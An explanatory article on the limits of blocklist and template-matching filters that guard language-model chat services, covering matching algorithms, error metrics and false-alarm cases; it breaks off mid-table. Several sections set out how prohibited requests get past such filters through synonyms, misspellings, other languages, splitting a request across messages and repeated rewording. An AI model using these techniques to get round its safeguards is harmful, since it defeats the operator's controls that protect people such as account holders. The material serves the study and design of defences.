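# Limits of blocklists and template-matching filters for prohibited requests

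## How a pattern filter decides on a request

A pattern filter is a program that accepts or refuses text by comparing it with fixed patterns. A pattern is a word, a phrase or a regular expression (a short formula that stands for a whole family of strings), and a text either matches it or does not. A template is a pattern with fixed parts and open slots, such as "home address of [name]". Companies that run chatbots and other services built on language models use pattern filters against prohibited requests, which are requests that the system must refuse under its policy, however the user words them. The most common pattern filter is the blocklist, which refuses any text that matches a pattern on the list. An allowlist contains the accepted inputs, and the system refuses everything else.

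Pattern filters are much older than language models. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, readers kept "kill files" of patterns for subjects and authors they didn't want to see, and their newsreading program hid any article whose header matched. Larry Wall's newsreader rn was the first to have the feature. Web forums and chat rooms later ran word filters on everything their users posted, deleting swear words or replacing them with asterisks. A kill file affected only the reader who wrote it, but word filters, like filters in front of language models, enforce an operator's rule on other people, some of whom want to get around it.

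### Rules about wording and rules about meaning

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant that can look up account records. The bank's policy forbids the assistant to reveal another customer's home address. Whether a request is prohibited depends on what the person asking would learn. "Please give me the home address of Maria Keller" and "Where does Maria Keller live?" are both prohibited when a stranger types them, but "How do I change my home address?" is permitted.

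A pattern filter cannot apply that policy directly. Somebody at the bank has to write a substitute rule, such as "refuse any message that contains the phrase *home address*", and hope that it gives the same result as the policy often enough.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic constraints, which concern the string itself, from semantic constraints, which concern its content. Their example of a syntactic constraint is a ban on ethnic slurs from a given set; a ban on instructions for illegal activities is semantic. They use "censorship" for any method by which a provider regulates a model's input or output strings. They write a filter as a function $f$ on $\Sigma^*$, the set of all strings of tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Let $P$ be the subset of $\Sigma^*$ that the provider permits. The filter returns every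 string $x$ in $P$ unchanged, so $f(x) = x$, and replaces every other string with $r$, so $f(x) = r$, where $r$ is itself in $P$ and is typically a stock refusal.

The formula does not specify how the provider determines whether $x$ is in $P$, and the test differs between the two kinds of constraint. Under a syntactic constraint, the provider mechanically checks whether the string contains a pattern, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a later version of the same argument. Under a semantic constraint, membership depends on what the text conveys, which can stay the same even after every word has changed. The 2023 paper illustrates the difference with profanity. If the rule forbids only the swear word, a transformed text without that word is permissible, even if the reader can recover the original.

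Let $P$ be the set of messages that the bank's policy permits, and $Q$ the set of messages that contain none of the bank's patterns. A correctly programmed filter tests membership of $Q$ without error, so all of its mistakes occur where $Q$ and $P$ differ. It lets through any prohibited request in $Q$ (a miss) and refuses any permitted request outside $Q$ (a false alarm). Better matching code will not fix either kind of mistake, because the code already applies the pattern list correctly.

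How far $Q$ and $P$ differ depends heavily on the policy. *Create your guardrail*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a product that supports rules about meaning and rules about wording. A company can configure a banking assistant to avoid a topic such as illegal investment advice, which calls for a classifier (a trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category). It can also list words to detect and block, such as the names of competitors. If the policy is "do not mention these competitors", it is nearly all about wording, so $Q$ comes close to $P$. For the home-address policy, $Q$ matches $P$ much less closely. Maria Keller may herself log in and ask for the home address of Maria Keller, in exactly the stranger's words. The policy permits her request and prohibits the stranger's, so a filter that has access only to the text must be wrong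 about one of them.

### One message, step by step

The stranger types "Please give me the HOME  address of Maria Keller!", with "HOME" in capitals and an accidental double space after it. The bank's blocklist contains the phrase "home address".

The program first cleans up the text. It changes capitals to lower case, reduces runs of spaces to a single space and removes punctuation, which leaves "please give me the home address of maria keller". Without this step, a strict comparison would fail at the capital H. Some products leave part of the clean-up to the customer. Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner*, which documents a component that screens prompts for listed strings, shows a setting for case-sensitive matching. Removing capitals also removes information. Chase the bank becomes the same word as the verb "chase", and nothing marks "maria keller" as a name, so a template with a slot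 for a name has one clue fewer to work with.

Next the program splits the text at the spaces and gets nine words. Some matching methods don't need this step, and its result depends on how the clean-up treated punctuation. If the stranger had typed "home-address", the clean-up might have deleted the hyphen, leaving the single word "homeaddress", or replaced it with a space, leaving two words. Only the two-word version contains the listed phrase.

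The program then searches for "home" directly followed by "address" and finds them as the fifth and sixth words. The result is a yes, with no degree of match on which the bank could set a threshold. The other seven words don't affect the result.

The operator decides separately what the filter does after a match. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a word filter with two possible actions. One blocks the content and replaces it with a prepared message. The other only reports that a listed word occurred, so an operator can see what a new entry would have blocked before switching it on. Protect AI's scanner can instead replace the offending string with a marker and let the rest through. That makes little sense for the bank's incoming messages, because the model would receive odd requests such as "please give me the [REDACT] of Maria Keller". The bank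 chooses to block, so the stranger gets a stock reply and the model never receives his message.

### Four ways to match

So far, "match" has meant that two listed words appear side by side. Some filters use other definitions, which give different results on the stranger's message. The table uses the message after clean-up.

| Method | Pattern | Stranger's message | Nearby cases |
|---|---|---|---|
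| Exact, on the whole message | `home address` | no match | matches only a message that consists of these two words |
| Substring | `home address` | match | also matches "home addresses" |
| Whole word | `home address` | match | does not match "home addresses" |
| Regular expression | `home address(es)? of [a-z]+` | match | matches "home addresses of customers", does not match "change my home address" |

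Exact matching on whole messages suits menus and fixed commands, but it is of little use when people type freely, because hardly anybody will type the listed string and nothing else. Product documentation often uses "exact match" more loosely. In AWS's word filter, it refers to words and phrases within a prompt or response, and each custom entry can have at most three words. The bank could enter "home address of" but not that phrase followed by a customer's full name.

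Substring matching looks for the listed characters in order and ignores word boundaries, so short entries can match inside unrelated words. Protect AI's sample configuration lists financial firms that a company might not want in its prompts, and one entry is "Citi". With case ignored, that entry also matches "cities" and "citizen", so a customer who asks which cities have a branch would trigger the filter. Whole-word matching would avoid this. The two modes are easy to confuse, and the sample's code selects substring matching while the sentence below it explains the result in terms of whole words. The list is also missing a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance". The sample is written in Python, which joins adjacent strings without raising an error, so the list contains "ChaseM1 Finance" instead of the two firms' names.

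A filter can also use a rule between substring and whole-word matching. Aho and Corasick (1975) describe such rules in *Efficient String Matching*, as part of a search program for the technical libraries of Bell Laboratories. They observe that a librarian who searched for "ion" would usually be glad to find "ions" as well, but not "motion". Their program let the searcher specify whether letters could come before the keyword, after it, on both sides or on neither. If the bank allowed letters after "home address" but not before it, its filter would catch the plural without matching every word that contains "home".

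In the regular expression in the last row, the question mark makes "es" optional, and `[a-z]+` matches any unbroken run of lower-case letters. The expression is thus a version of the template "home address of [name]". It lets through a customer's request to change his own address, as long as he doesn't write "of". But its slot accepts any word, so it also matches "Please update the home address of my account", with "my" in place of the name. To avoid this, the bank would have to compare the word in the slot with its list of customers. Microsoft lets its customers use regular expressions as well as ordinary terms in the blocklists they attach to a model. Regular expressions work best for text with a fixed format, such as account numbers.

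### How one pass checks thousands of patterns

A blocklist can be long; AWS, for example, allows up to 10,000 items in a custom word filter. The simplest way to check a message is to try each entry in turn at every position in the text, which takes time proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the length of the text. For 10,000 entries and a 200-character message, that is two million attempted matches.

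Aho and Corasick found a way to search for all the entries at once. They turn the list into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from state to state as it reads each character. Each keyword is a path from the initial state, with one step per letter, and keywords that begin with the same letters share the start of their paths. Their example uses the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers". The path for "hers" continues the path for "he", and "his" shares the initial "h" with both, so the whole list needs only ten states. Each state represents how much of some keyword the latest letters have spelled out.

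The machine uses three tables. The first gives the next state for each letter that continues a path. The second, the failure table, applies when the next letter does not continue the path. The machine then moves to the state for the longest ending of what it has just read that is also the beginning of a keyword, without going back to the start of the word or text. After "she", for instance, it moves to the state for "he". The third table lists the keywords that are complete at each state.

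On the text "ushers", the machine stays in its initial state for "u" and then follows the path for "she". At "e" it reports two keywords, "she" and "he", because both end there. No keyword begins with "sher", so at "r" the machine falls back from "she" to "he" and then moves on to "her". The final "s" completes "hers". The machine has read six letters in seven moves and found three overlapping keywords, without going back to an earlier letter to start a new match.

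The maximum number of moves depends only on the length of the text. Each letter causes exactly one forward move, which takes the machine at most one step further from its initial state. Each drop brings it back at least one step. The machine cannot retreat further than it has advanced, so there are fewer drops than letters, and a text of $n$ letters takes fewer than $2n$ moves in all. The 200-character message therefore takes fewer than 400 moves, whether the list has ten entries or ten thousand. A longer list does need more memory, and building the machine takes time proportional to the total length of the keywords, but the operator builds it only once.

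Aho and Corasick wanted faster matching for a library program that searched the titles in an index of about 150,000 citations. The first version of the program used the obvious method. In one sample run with 15 keywords, the old version took 0.79 hours of processor time and the new one took 0.18. With 24 keywords, the old version took 1.27 hours, about 60 per cent more, while the new one took only 0.21. Most of the new version's time went on reading and unpacking the text, and the time spent on matching was insignificant.

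General regular expressions take more computing resources to match than lists of plain keywords. The same paper describes one method whose checking time grows with the length of the expression multiplied by the length of the text. A second method again makes a single move per letter, but in the worst case an expression of length $r$ needs on the order of $2^r$ states, or about a million for an expression of twenty symbols. Many useful expressions need far fewer, but an operator with thousands of entries still has reason to keep most of them as plain words.

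A blocklist is fast and takes little computation because it only compares letters. An operator can run it on every message, even though most are harmless.

### Before the model, after it, or both

The bank filters requests before they reach the language model, but it could also filter the model's responses. *Denied words*, a chatbot vendor's help page, explains that when an input filter finds a match, the chatbot does not send the content to the model, and when an output filter finds one, the chatbot discards the model's response. Microsoft and AWS both provide separate switches for input and output filters.

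The same list will rarely suit both inputs and outputs. Glukhov and colleagues note that the permissible strings can differ between the two. The bank's input patterns have to describe how people ask for an address, while its output patterns can describe what an address looks like, such as a number, a street name and a postcode. That output filter would block the answer to "Where does Maria Keller live?", although the question contains no listed phrase. It would also stop the assistant from telling anyone where the nearest branch is, or from reading a customer's own address back to her for confirmation.

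The filter's position also affects how much work is wasted on a refused request. An input filter avoids running the model on a message the bank will refuse anyway. By the time an output filter runs, the model has written its answer and the assistant may have fetched the address from the bank's records. However, an output filter can edit an answer instead of blocking it. Protect AI has a scanner for model output that replaces each listed name with a marker and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which makes more sense for an answer than for a question.

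When one filter checks the request and another checks the answer, a prohibited request succeeds only if both filters miss it. There should then be fewer misses than with either filter alone, or at worst the same number. But a permitted request now fails if either filter blocks it, so the second filter's false alarms add to those of the first.

### Counting the errors

To judge how well its filter works, the bank needs to count four outcomes. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them are prohibited requests for somebody else's address, and the only filter checks the input for the phrase "home address". These figures are invented but consistent with each other.

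| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited request** | 60 caught ("Please give me the home address of Maria Keller") | 40 misses ("Where does Maria Keller live?") |
| **Permitted request** | 240 false alarms ("How do I change my home address?") | 9,660 correctly passed ("What is my balance?") |

Statisticians call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Recall is the share of prohibited requests that the filter catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were prohibited. The filter blocked 300 requests, of which 60 were prohibited, so its precision is 20 per cent and four out of five refusals were false positives.

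The share of correct decisions is almost useless as a measure here. The filter decided correctly on 9,720 of 10,000 messages, or 97.2 per cent, but a filter that never blocked anything would score 99 per cent.

Changing the list usually moves recall and precision in opposite directions. If the bank replaced its phrase with the template "home address of [name]", it would avoid most of the 240 false alarms, because people who want to update their own details rarely write "of" and a name. It would also miss "Maria Keller's home address, please", which the original phrase caught. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to reveal an address than to annoy a customer, which the table doesn't measure.

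Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are prohibited, which is 1 per cent in the example. If the same filter still catches 60 per cent of prohibited requests and blocks 2.4 per cent of permitted ones, but on a channel where one message in ten is prohibited, it catches 600, raises about 218 false alarms, and has a precision of 73 per cent. On a test set in which half of the requests are prohibited, its precision would be 96 per cent. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of the data behind it, and a test set with many prohibited requests will make any filter look more precise than it would be where such requests are rare.

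The bank would find precision much easier to measure than recall. The 300 blocked messages are all in the log, and an employee can read them in an afternoon. The 40 misses are scattered, unmarked, among the 9,700 messages that went through, and someone who reads a hundred of those 9,700 at random can expect to find fewer than one miss.

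## Why pattern filters miss prohibited requests

The bank's filter missed 40 prohibited requests, none of which contained the phrase "home address". Most people who write such requests don't know the bank has a blocklist and happen to use other words.

### How one request comes to have many texts

A synonym is enough to get a request past a filter. A stranger who asks for Maria Keller's "street address" or "place of residence" gets past a bank's filter for "home address", though the bank can then add both phrases. Paraphrases are harder to block because they can change the grammar as well as the vocabulary. "Where does Maria Keller live?" has no noun for the address, and its other words are too common to block. A filter that refused every message containing "where" and "live" would also refuse a customer who asks where he can find live exchange rates.

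A filter can miss a word on a bank's blocklist when the word appears in an inflected form. English nouns have few forms, so a bank in London needs only a handful of extra entries, but a bank in Helsinki has to cover about fifteen Finnish cases, in singular and plural, plus possessive endings. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) examined a sample of sentences in which its word lists had found nothing, partly to see how often a missing plural or verb form was the cause.

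Misspelling produces far more variants. Dropping, adding or mistyping one letter in "address", or swapping two neighbouring letters, can produce 385 different strings. Whole-word matching misses all of them, although the assistant will understand nearly every one. Text normalisation and fuzzy matching can catch some of them.

A request in another language may share nothing with the list except the customer's name. "Wo wohnt Maria Keller?" is German for "Where does Maria Keller live?", and a language model that has learned German can answer it even if the bank never meant to serve German speakers. The bank would need a new list for each language the model can read, and each list would still miss some synonyms, inflections and misspellings.

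Vocabulary also changes after the bank has written its list. People shorten "address" to "addy", and they ask a friend to "drop a pin" when they want a location on a map. An employee who notices "addy" can add it to the list, but the bank can't block "pin", because its customers often write about their PINs. A search for new strings would also miss "pin", since only its meaning is new. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (2026) describes a program that searches Reddit for new words. In a test on 53 words that had come into use after 2015, the program found 20. Of the 33 it missed, 17 were excluded because they had already appeared on Reddit in an unrelated sense.

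An indirect request leaves the assistant to infer what the person wants. For example, a stranger who wants Maria Keller's address might ask the assistant to fill in a delivery label for her, without mentioning an address. The operator could add "delivery label" to the blocklist, but the next person might ask for directions from the station to her front door. The online gaming platform Roblox has a classifier for personal information whose definitions cover attempts to obtain it by "direct or implicit methods". As an assistant gets better at inferring what people want, it can fulfil more of these indirect requests, while the blocklist stays the same.

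A request can also be spread over several messages. Suppose a stranger writes that he has a parcel for Maria Keller, then asks for her town, street and house number in three separate messages. A filter that checks each message separately never checks the whole request, and even joined together, the four messages don't contain the phrase "home address". Some people deliberately split a request into harmless parts, but this also happens in ordinary conversation. According to The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025), a question about a child's age or origin may look innocent alone but take on a different meaning in a longer exchange.

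### Counting the wordings

Suppose the stranger's request has four parts: an opening ("please give me"), the thing he wants ("the home address"), the person ("of Maria Keller") and a purpose ("for a delivery"). If each part has six interchangeable alternatives, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 ways to write the request. A list of 100 complete wordings covers 7.7 per cent of them, and each new entry adds only one more. A fifth part with six alternatives would raise the total to 7,776, and the same list would cover 1.3 per cent.

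Real blocklists rarely contain complete sentences, and shorter patterns cover many more wordings. The single entry "home address" matches regardless of the other three parts, so it covers 216 of the 1,296 wordings. Six entries, one for each way of naming the address, cover them all. But this works only if the bank contains all six, and "Where does Maria Keller live?" doesn't have that part at all. If the bank lists combinations of two parts to reduce false alarms, it needs 36 entries instead of six.

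So far the count treats all wordings as equally likely, which understates what a list can do. People use some wordings far more often than others. In many kinds of text, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, a regularity known as Zipf's law. Assume, purely for the example, that the same holds for the stranger's $N = 1{,}296$ wordings. The $k$-th most common wording then accounts for this share of all requests:

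$$p_k = \frac{1}{k\,H_N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx 7.74$$

A list of the $n$ most common wordings catches the share $H_n / H_N$.

| Entries in the list | Share of wordings covered | Share of requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 67% |
| 200 | 15.4% | 76% |
| 600 | 46.3% | 90% |
| 1,296 | 100% | 100% |

The first ten entries catch about twice as many requests as the last thousand combined. After that, each doubling of the list adds about nine percentage points, so each additional point takes more entries than the one before. This also makes a new blocklist look better than it is, because the bank's employees think of the common wordings first, see the number of misses drop sharply, and may expect the next hundred entries to do as much.

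The bank in the example could finish its list, but real requests have no maximum length or fixed vocabulary, so no list can cover every wording. If there were a million wordings with the same kind of distribution, the 100 most common would catch 36 per cent of requests, and the bank would need about 237,000 entries to catch 90 per cent. Hardly any of the rare wordings would come up twice, so adding one after a miss would do almost nothing to prevent the next miss.

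Whole requests may not follow Zipf's law closely, but measurements of a real word list show a similar concentration. ETOX is a program that marks text as toxic (abusive or obscene) if it contains a word from a list, and it has lists for many languages. *MuTox* (2024) compares ETOX with a trained classifier. In English, ETOX matched 110 different entries, but its recall was only about 31 per cent, and variants of two swear words contributed more than 15 percentage points of that. In Spanish, the recall was spread over many more words.

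### Measured recall on ordinary text

Most public measurements concern abusive language rather than requests to a chatbot, but they still show what happens when a filter depends on particular words that writers don't need to use.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections through AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. Twitch says that AutoMod uses machine learning, so it isn't purely a pattern filter, but the results suggest that it relies heavily on slurs. At its strictest setting, it caught 22 per cent of the hateful comments overall. On two collections of implicit hate, which works by insinuation and stereotype, it caught 6 and 7 per cent. About nine in ten of the misses contained no profanity. When the researchers replaced neutral group names with slurs for the same groups in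 110 of the hateful comments AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them.

The researchers also tested whether the surrounding conversation affected AutoMod's filtering. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is consistent with a filter that judges each message alone. But the test provides little evidence about requests spread over several messages, because each hateful message was complete on its own.

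The recall of a word list varies widely across languages. *MuTox* tested ETOX on transcripts of speech in 30 languages and found an average recall of 35 per cent. The table shows the results for some of these languages.

| Language | Toxic items in the test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 173 | 89% | 17% |
| Polish | 129 | 88% | 12% |
| German | 362 | 36% | 43% |
| English | 486 | 31% | 40% |
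| Dutch | 174 | 11% | 6% |
| Mandarin | 140 | 0% | 0% |
| Urdu | 278 | 0% | 0% |

Finnish has the highest recall despite its many inflections, so a list can evidently handle them, but about five out of six Finnish items that ETOX marked were harmless. The zeros for Mandarin and Urdu are too extreme to be explained by chance in a small sample. They could come from the lists, from the speech recogniser that produced the transcripts, or from the way the program splits text into words, and the figures don't separate these causes. ETOX caught over 80 per cent of profanity but a much smaller share of hate speech and threats of violence, which have no standard vocabulary.

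A long word list that matches generously can miss less than a cautious classifier. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) compared three methods on Reddit comments in six languages. A word list found 53 per cent of the toxic comments, while Perspective API (Google's toxicity classifier) and the language model GPT-4 each found 8 per cent. The list found more partly because it flagged a great many comments, and its precision was 17 per cent. That suited the researchers, who wanted to find as many toxic threads as possible. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

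Whether a chatbot refuses a question can depend on the language it is asked in. In 2024 Microsoft added a layer to its chatbot Copilot that refused questions about elections. *Chatbots* (2024), a report by AI Forensics, a non-profit group that audits algorithms, found that Copilot refused only about half of such questions, while Google's Gemini refused 98 per cent. In a later academic version of the study, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues asked Copilot 100 questions about the European and American elections in ten languages, twice each. Copilot blocked 93 per cent of the questions about the European election in English and 23 per cent in Greek. For the American election, the rates ranged from 96 per cent in English to 20 per cent in German. If Microsoft meant the layer to refuse every election question, these rates are its recall.

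Stanusch and colleagues also varied the election terms in a smaller set of prompts. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 91 per cent of the prompts with American terms and 72 per cent of those with European ones. One would expect a pattern filter to be this sensitive to wording, but a poorly trained classifier could be too, and Microsoft hadn't published how the layer worked. When the team repeated part of the test three months later, the English rate had dropped from 90 to 30 per cent. AlgorithmWatch, another group that audits algorithms, recorded a rise in the blocking rate from about 35 to about 80 per cent between two of its own tests.

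A filter need not do worse outside English. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial classifier on messages about fraud, gambling and bullying. It caught 89 per cent of the harmful messages in English, 93 per cent in Ukrainian, and at least 89 per cent in every mixture of Ukrainian with another language. Subtle wording and multi-message conversations each lowered the share caught only from about 93 to 88 per cent. However, language models wrote all the test messages, and the classifier caught just 68 per cent of a small set written by a model not used for the others. The share caught in real use may therefore be lower.

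### When people learn what the filter blocks

When people aren't trying to evade a filter, their wording doesn't change in response to its blocklist. If 5 per cent of strangers write "street address" this year, about 5 per cent will probably do so next year, and an entry for that phrase will go on catching them. But people who want to get past the filter and can see what it refuses will abandon a wording soon after the filter starts blocking it. The entry then loses much of its value, and requests shift towards wordings the list doesn't cover.

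Even someone who knows nothing about the list can keep trying. Suppose the bank's filter catches each attempt with a probability of 60 per cent, independently of the others. A stranger who tries once gets through 40 per cent of the time, but one who tries up to five different wordings gets through 92 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.6^5$). Real attempts aren't independent. Changing only "please" to "kindly" gains nothing, while a person who guesses which phrase caused the refusal needs fewer than five tries. Recall per message therefore overstates how many determined people the filter stops.

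Shukla and colleagues tested deliberate disguise separately from implicit hate. They had a language model make six kinds of small change to 50 offensive expressions, such as altering the spelling, while keeping the meaning intact. Twitch's AutoMod had caught all the unchanged expressions, but its recall fell to 4 per cent for some kinds of change. For a few notorious slurs, however, it recognised every kind of change except one. Twitch may have put more work into the words that people most often disguise, though the researchers couldn't confirm this from outside the company.

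The most detailed recent figures on pattern-only filters come from an office system that drafts email replies. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, tested a guardrail that checks each draft with regular expressions and substrings before anyone sends it. It looks for personal data and for statements that break company policy, such as promises of a refund. On 29 labelled drafts, its precision was 0.733 and its recall 0.688. Those rates correspond to catching 11 of 16 drafts with violations and blocking four of 13 clean drafts.

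The guardrail missed five violations, all because of the form of the text. In some, a sensitive number was capitalized or punctuated differently from the pattern; in others, the draft made a forbidden promise in words that weren't on the list. This is partly due to the test's design. The team included at least ten clear violations and eight clean drafts, and wrote the rest to evade the guardrail's published patterns. If the guardrail caught all ten clear violations, it caught only one of the other six.

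The recall figure therefore depends on the mixture of clear and difficult violations. If the test had included twenty clear violations instead of ten, with the same six difficult ones, the guardrail's recall would have been 81 per cent. Grynets and colleagues warn that their figures show what kinds of error the guardrail makes, and that its error rates on real traffic may differ considerably. The bank's manager could use a test like theirs to learn what happens when a stranger has read the blocklist, but she would need a sample of ordinary requests to find out how many of those the filter misses.

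Roblox has to deal with users who learn from its filter on a very large scale. Its users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day (Roblox, 2025). Roblox forbids them to exchange phone numbers and other personal details in chat, but many want to. For years, the filter replaced a forbidden message with a row of hash signs. The sender could see at once that the wording had failed, and anyone trying to evade the rule could use that feedback to choose new wording.

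Roblox announced a wider chat filter in *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (March 2026). The old filter combined small specialised models with hand-written rules, which staff could update within minutes of a news event. According to the announcement, the models were good at finding words from a list but poor at finding terms that were still evolving. When the small models can't classify a case with confidence, the new filter passes it to much larger ones. Roblox says this version is better at detecting letters replaced with numbers or symbols and "more sophisticated attempts to bypass our filters". It also says that misses involving personal information have become 20 times rarer.

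That would be a large improvement, but Roblox doesn't give the starting rate. If the old filter caught 60 per cent of such messages, a twentyfold cut in misses raises recall to 98 per cent; if it caught 90 per cent, the new figure is 99.5 per cent. The announcement gives no comparable figure for false alarms, although it mentions that very large models often produce more of them. The press release describes the results as early ones from the company's own testing, so users had had little chance to learn what the new filter blocks.

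## Why pattern filters block permitted requests

The bank's filter blocked 240 permitted requests while catching 60 prohibited ones. A customer who wants to change his home address will write "home address", because he has no reason to look for other words.

### A forbidden string inside an innocent word

In April 1996, people in Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, couldn't open accounts with the internet provider AOL. AOL's profanity filter matched substrings, and the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. Programmers now call this kind of false alarm the Scunthorpe problem.

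Filters that look for drug names or malicious code can also catch harmless words. "Specialist" contains the name of Cialis, an erectile dysfunction drug that spammers often mention, and a software specialist in Scotland had trouble with his work email because of his job title. In 2001 Yahoo's email service began replacing strings that could form part of a malicious script. One rule changed "eval" to "review", so anyone who wrote "medieval" sent "medireview".

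Short blocklist entries are the most likely to match by accident. As a rough approximation, suppose a message consists of 200 random letters. A given three-letter string has one chance in 17,576 ($26^3$) of appearing at each of 198 positions, so about one message in 89 contains it. About one message in 2,320 contains a given four-letter string, and about one in 60,000 contains a given five-letter string. A list of a thousand four-letter strings would match about a third of all messages. Real letters aren't random, and a string that resembles part of an English word appears far more often than these estimates suggest.

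Whole-word matching would have let Scunthorpe through, but it depends on finding where words begin and end, and Chinese is written without spaces between words. In July 2011, after rumours that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, searches in China for his surname stopped returning results. His surname is written with the character for "river", so searches for the Yangtze, or Chang Jiang, failed too.

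An operator can also keep substring matching and add exceptions, but it usually learns which ones it needs from the people it has blocked. In 2004 Craig Cockburn, the software specialist with the email trouble, also found that he couldn't use his surname on Hotmail. Hotmail first told him to write it with a zero in place of the "o", the kind of disguise people use to evade filters, and only later lifted the ban.

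### A word with more than one meaning

Whole-word matching doesn't help when a word also has an innocent meaning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which programmers use for stopping a computer process. In 2006, a Manchester man's emails to the local council about a planning application didn't get through because he had called a building an "erection". Abbreviations are worse because the same letters can have many unrelated meanings. Facebook had filters for "CP", which can mean child pornography, and CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, lost its page for a year.

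In early 2025 the US Defense Department ordered the armed forces to remove online content that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes a database of images that the military had marked for removal. It included a picture of the Enola Gay, the bomber that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and photos of service members with the surname Gay. It also included several photos of a dredging project in California, apparently because a local engineer was named Gay, and a photo of army biologists, seemingly because they were recording the gender of fish.

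The reporters inferred these causes from the entries and cite no official who described a keyword search, but the speed of the work makes one likely. The Marine Corps had one civilian employee available for the job and estimated that this person had identified at least 10,000 images. If the work began with the order of 26 February, that is more than a thousand images a day until the report on 7 March. But a simple word search doesn't obviously explain every entry. The reporters found no reason for the removal of a photo titled "Deadlift contenders raise the bar pound by pound".

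The Pentagon later admitted that it had wrongly taken down pages about a Black Medal of Honor winner and Japanese American service members (Willingham, Kelleher and Copp, 2025, *Pentagon restores some webpages honoring minority service members but defends DEI purge*). The admission concerns different pages, so it doesn't establish how the bomber got onto the list.

### Mentioning a subject without acting on it

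Suppose a customer writes to the bank's assistant: "A man who said he was from your bank rang me and asked for my home address. What should I do?" The policy permits this request, and the bank would want to answer it quickly, but the filter blocks it because it contains "home address". The phrase means what the bank intended when it wrote the list, but the customer is describing someone else's request for an address. The filter matches only the phrase, which can appear in both kinds of request.

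The narrower template "home address of [name]" has the same weakness. It would allow the first message but block "My ex-husband has found out the home address of my sister. Can you put extra security on her account?"

Anyone who reports on a forbidden subject, teaches it or tries to prevent it has to name it. In February 2003, British members of parliament discovered that a new spam filter was blocking emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which they were debating.

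After people trying to evade the filter stop using a blocklisted phrase, victims and teachers keep using it. The entry then catches fewer prohibited requests but blocks as many permitted ones as before, so its precision falls.

Testing for this kind of error requires permitted requests that closely resemble prohibited ones. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write examples that broke a particular safety rule, then rewrite them to comply with the rule while keeping the same topic. A word list would do badly on these pairs because the two versions share many words. However, the 19 systems tested were trained models and commercial moderation services, so the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate for pattern filters.

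### Names that several people share

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, stop partway through, delete the text and show an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Willison (2024) adds Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list. He says the fault affected only the ChatGPT apps and not OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models.

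OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses, and that it had fixed the error. It also said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but it declined to discuss individual cases.

The rest is inference. Answers disappeared halfway through in the apps but not in the API, which suggests that a separate program was checking the model's output. A blocklist of names would behave this way. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that OpenAI had hard-coded the names to avoid legal threats, and guesses that deletion requests under European privacy law explain some of them. It also says that other reporting on the causes was little more than speculation.

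The theory about legal threats fits some names better than others. Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery, and Turley had complained of invented accusations of sexual harassment. But Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

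The professor in that headline was David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name as an alias. Mayer's family said the confusion had thwarted his travel plans, frozen his payments and blocked his letters for years. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to ChatGPT's error, so any connection remains a guess. But his trouble with the watch list shows what can happen when a system treats a name as if it identified only one person.

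Entrepreneur reported that after the fix, ChatGPT said "David Mayer" could refer to several people because the name is relatively common. The other five names still caused errors. Likewise, if the bank put "Maria Keller" on its blocklist after one customer of that name complained, every other Maria Keller would be unable to give her name to the assistant. Even when a name identifies the right person, most questions about that person are harmless. Someone who asked ChatGPT about Zittrain's research on internet governance got the same error as someone looking for gossip.

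### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose the bank's assistant now receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are prohibited requests. An improved filter catches 80 per cent of the prohibited requests and blocks only 2 per cent of the permitted ones.

| | Messages | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 100 | 80 |
| Permitted | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,078 |

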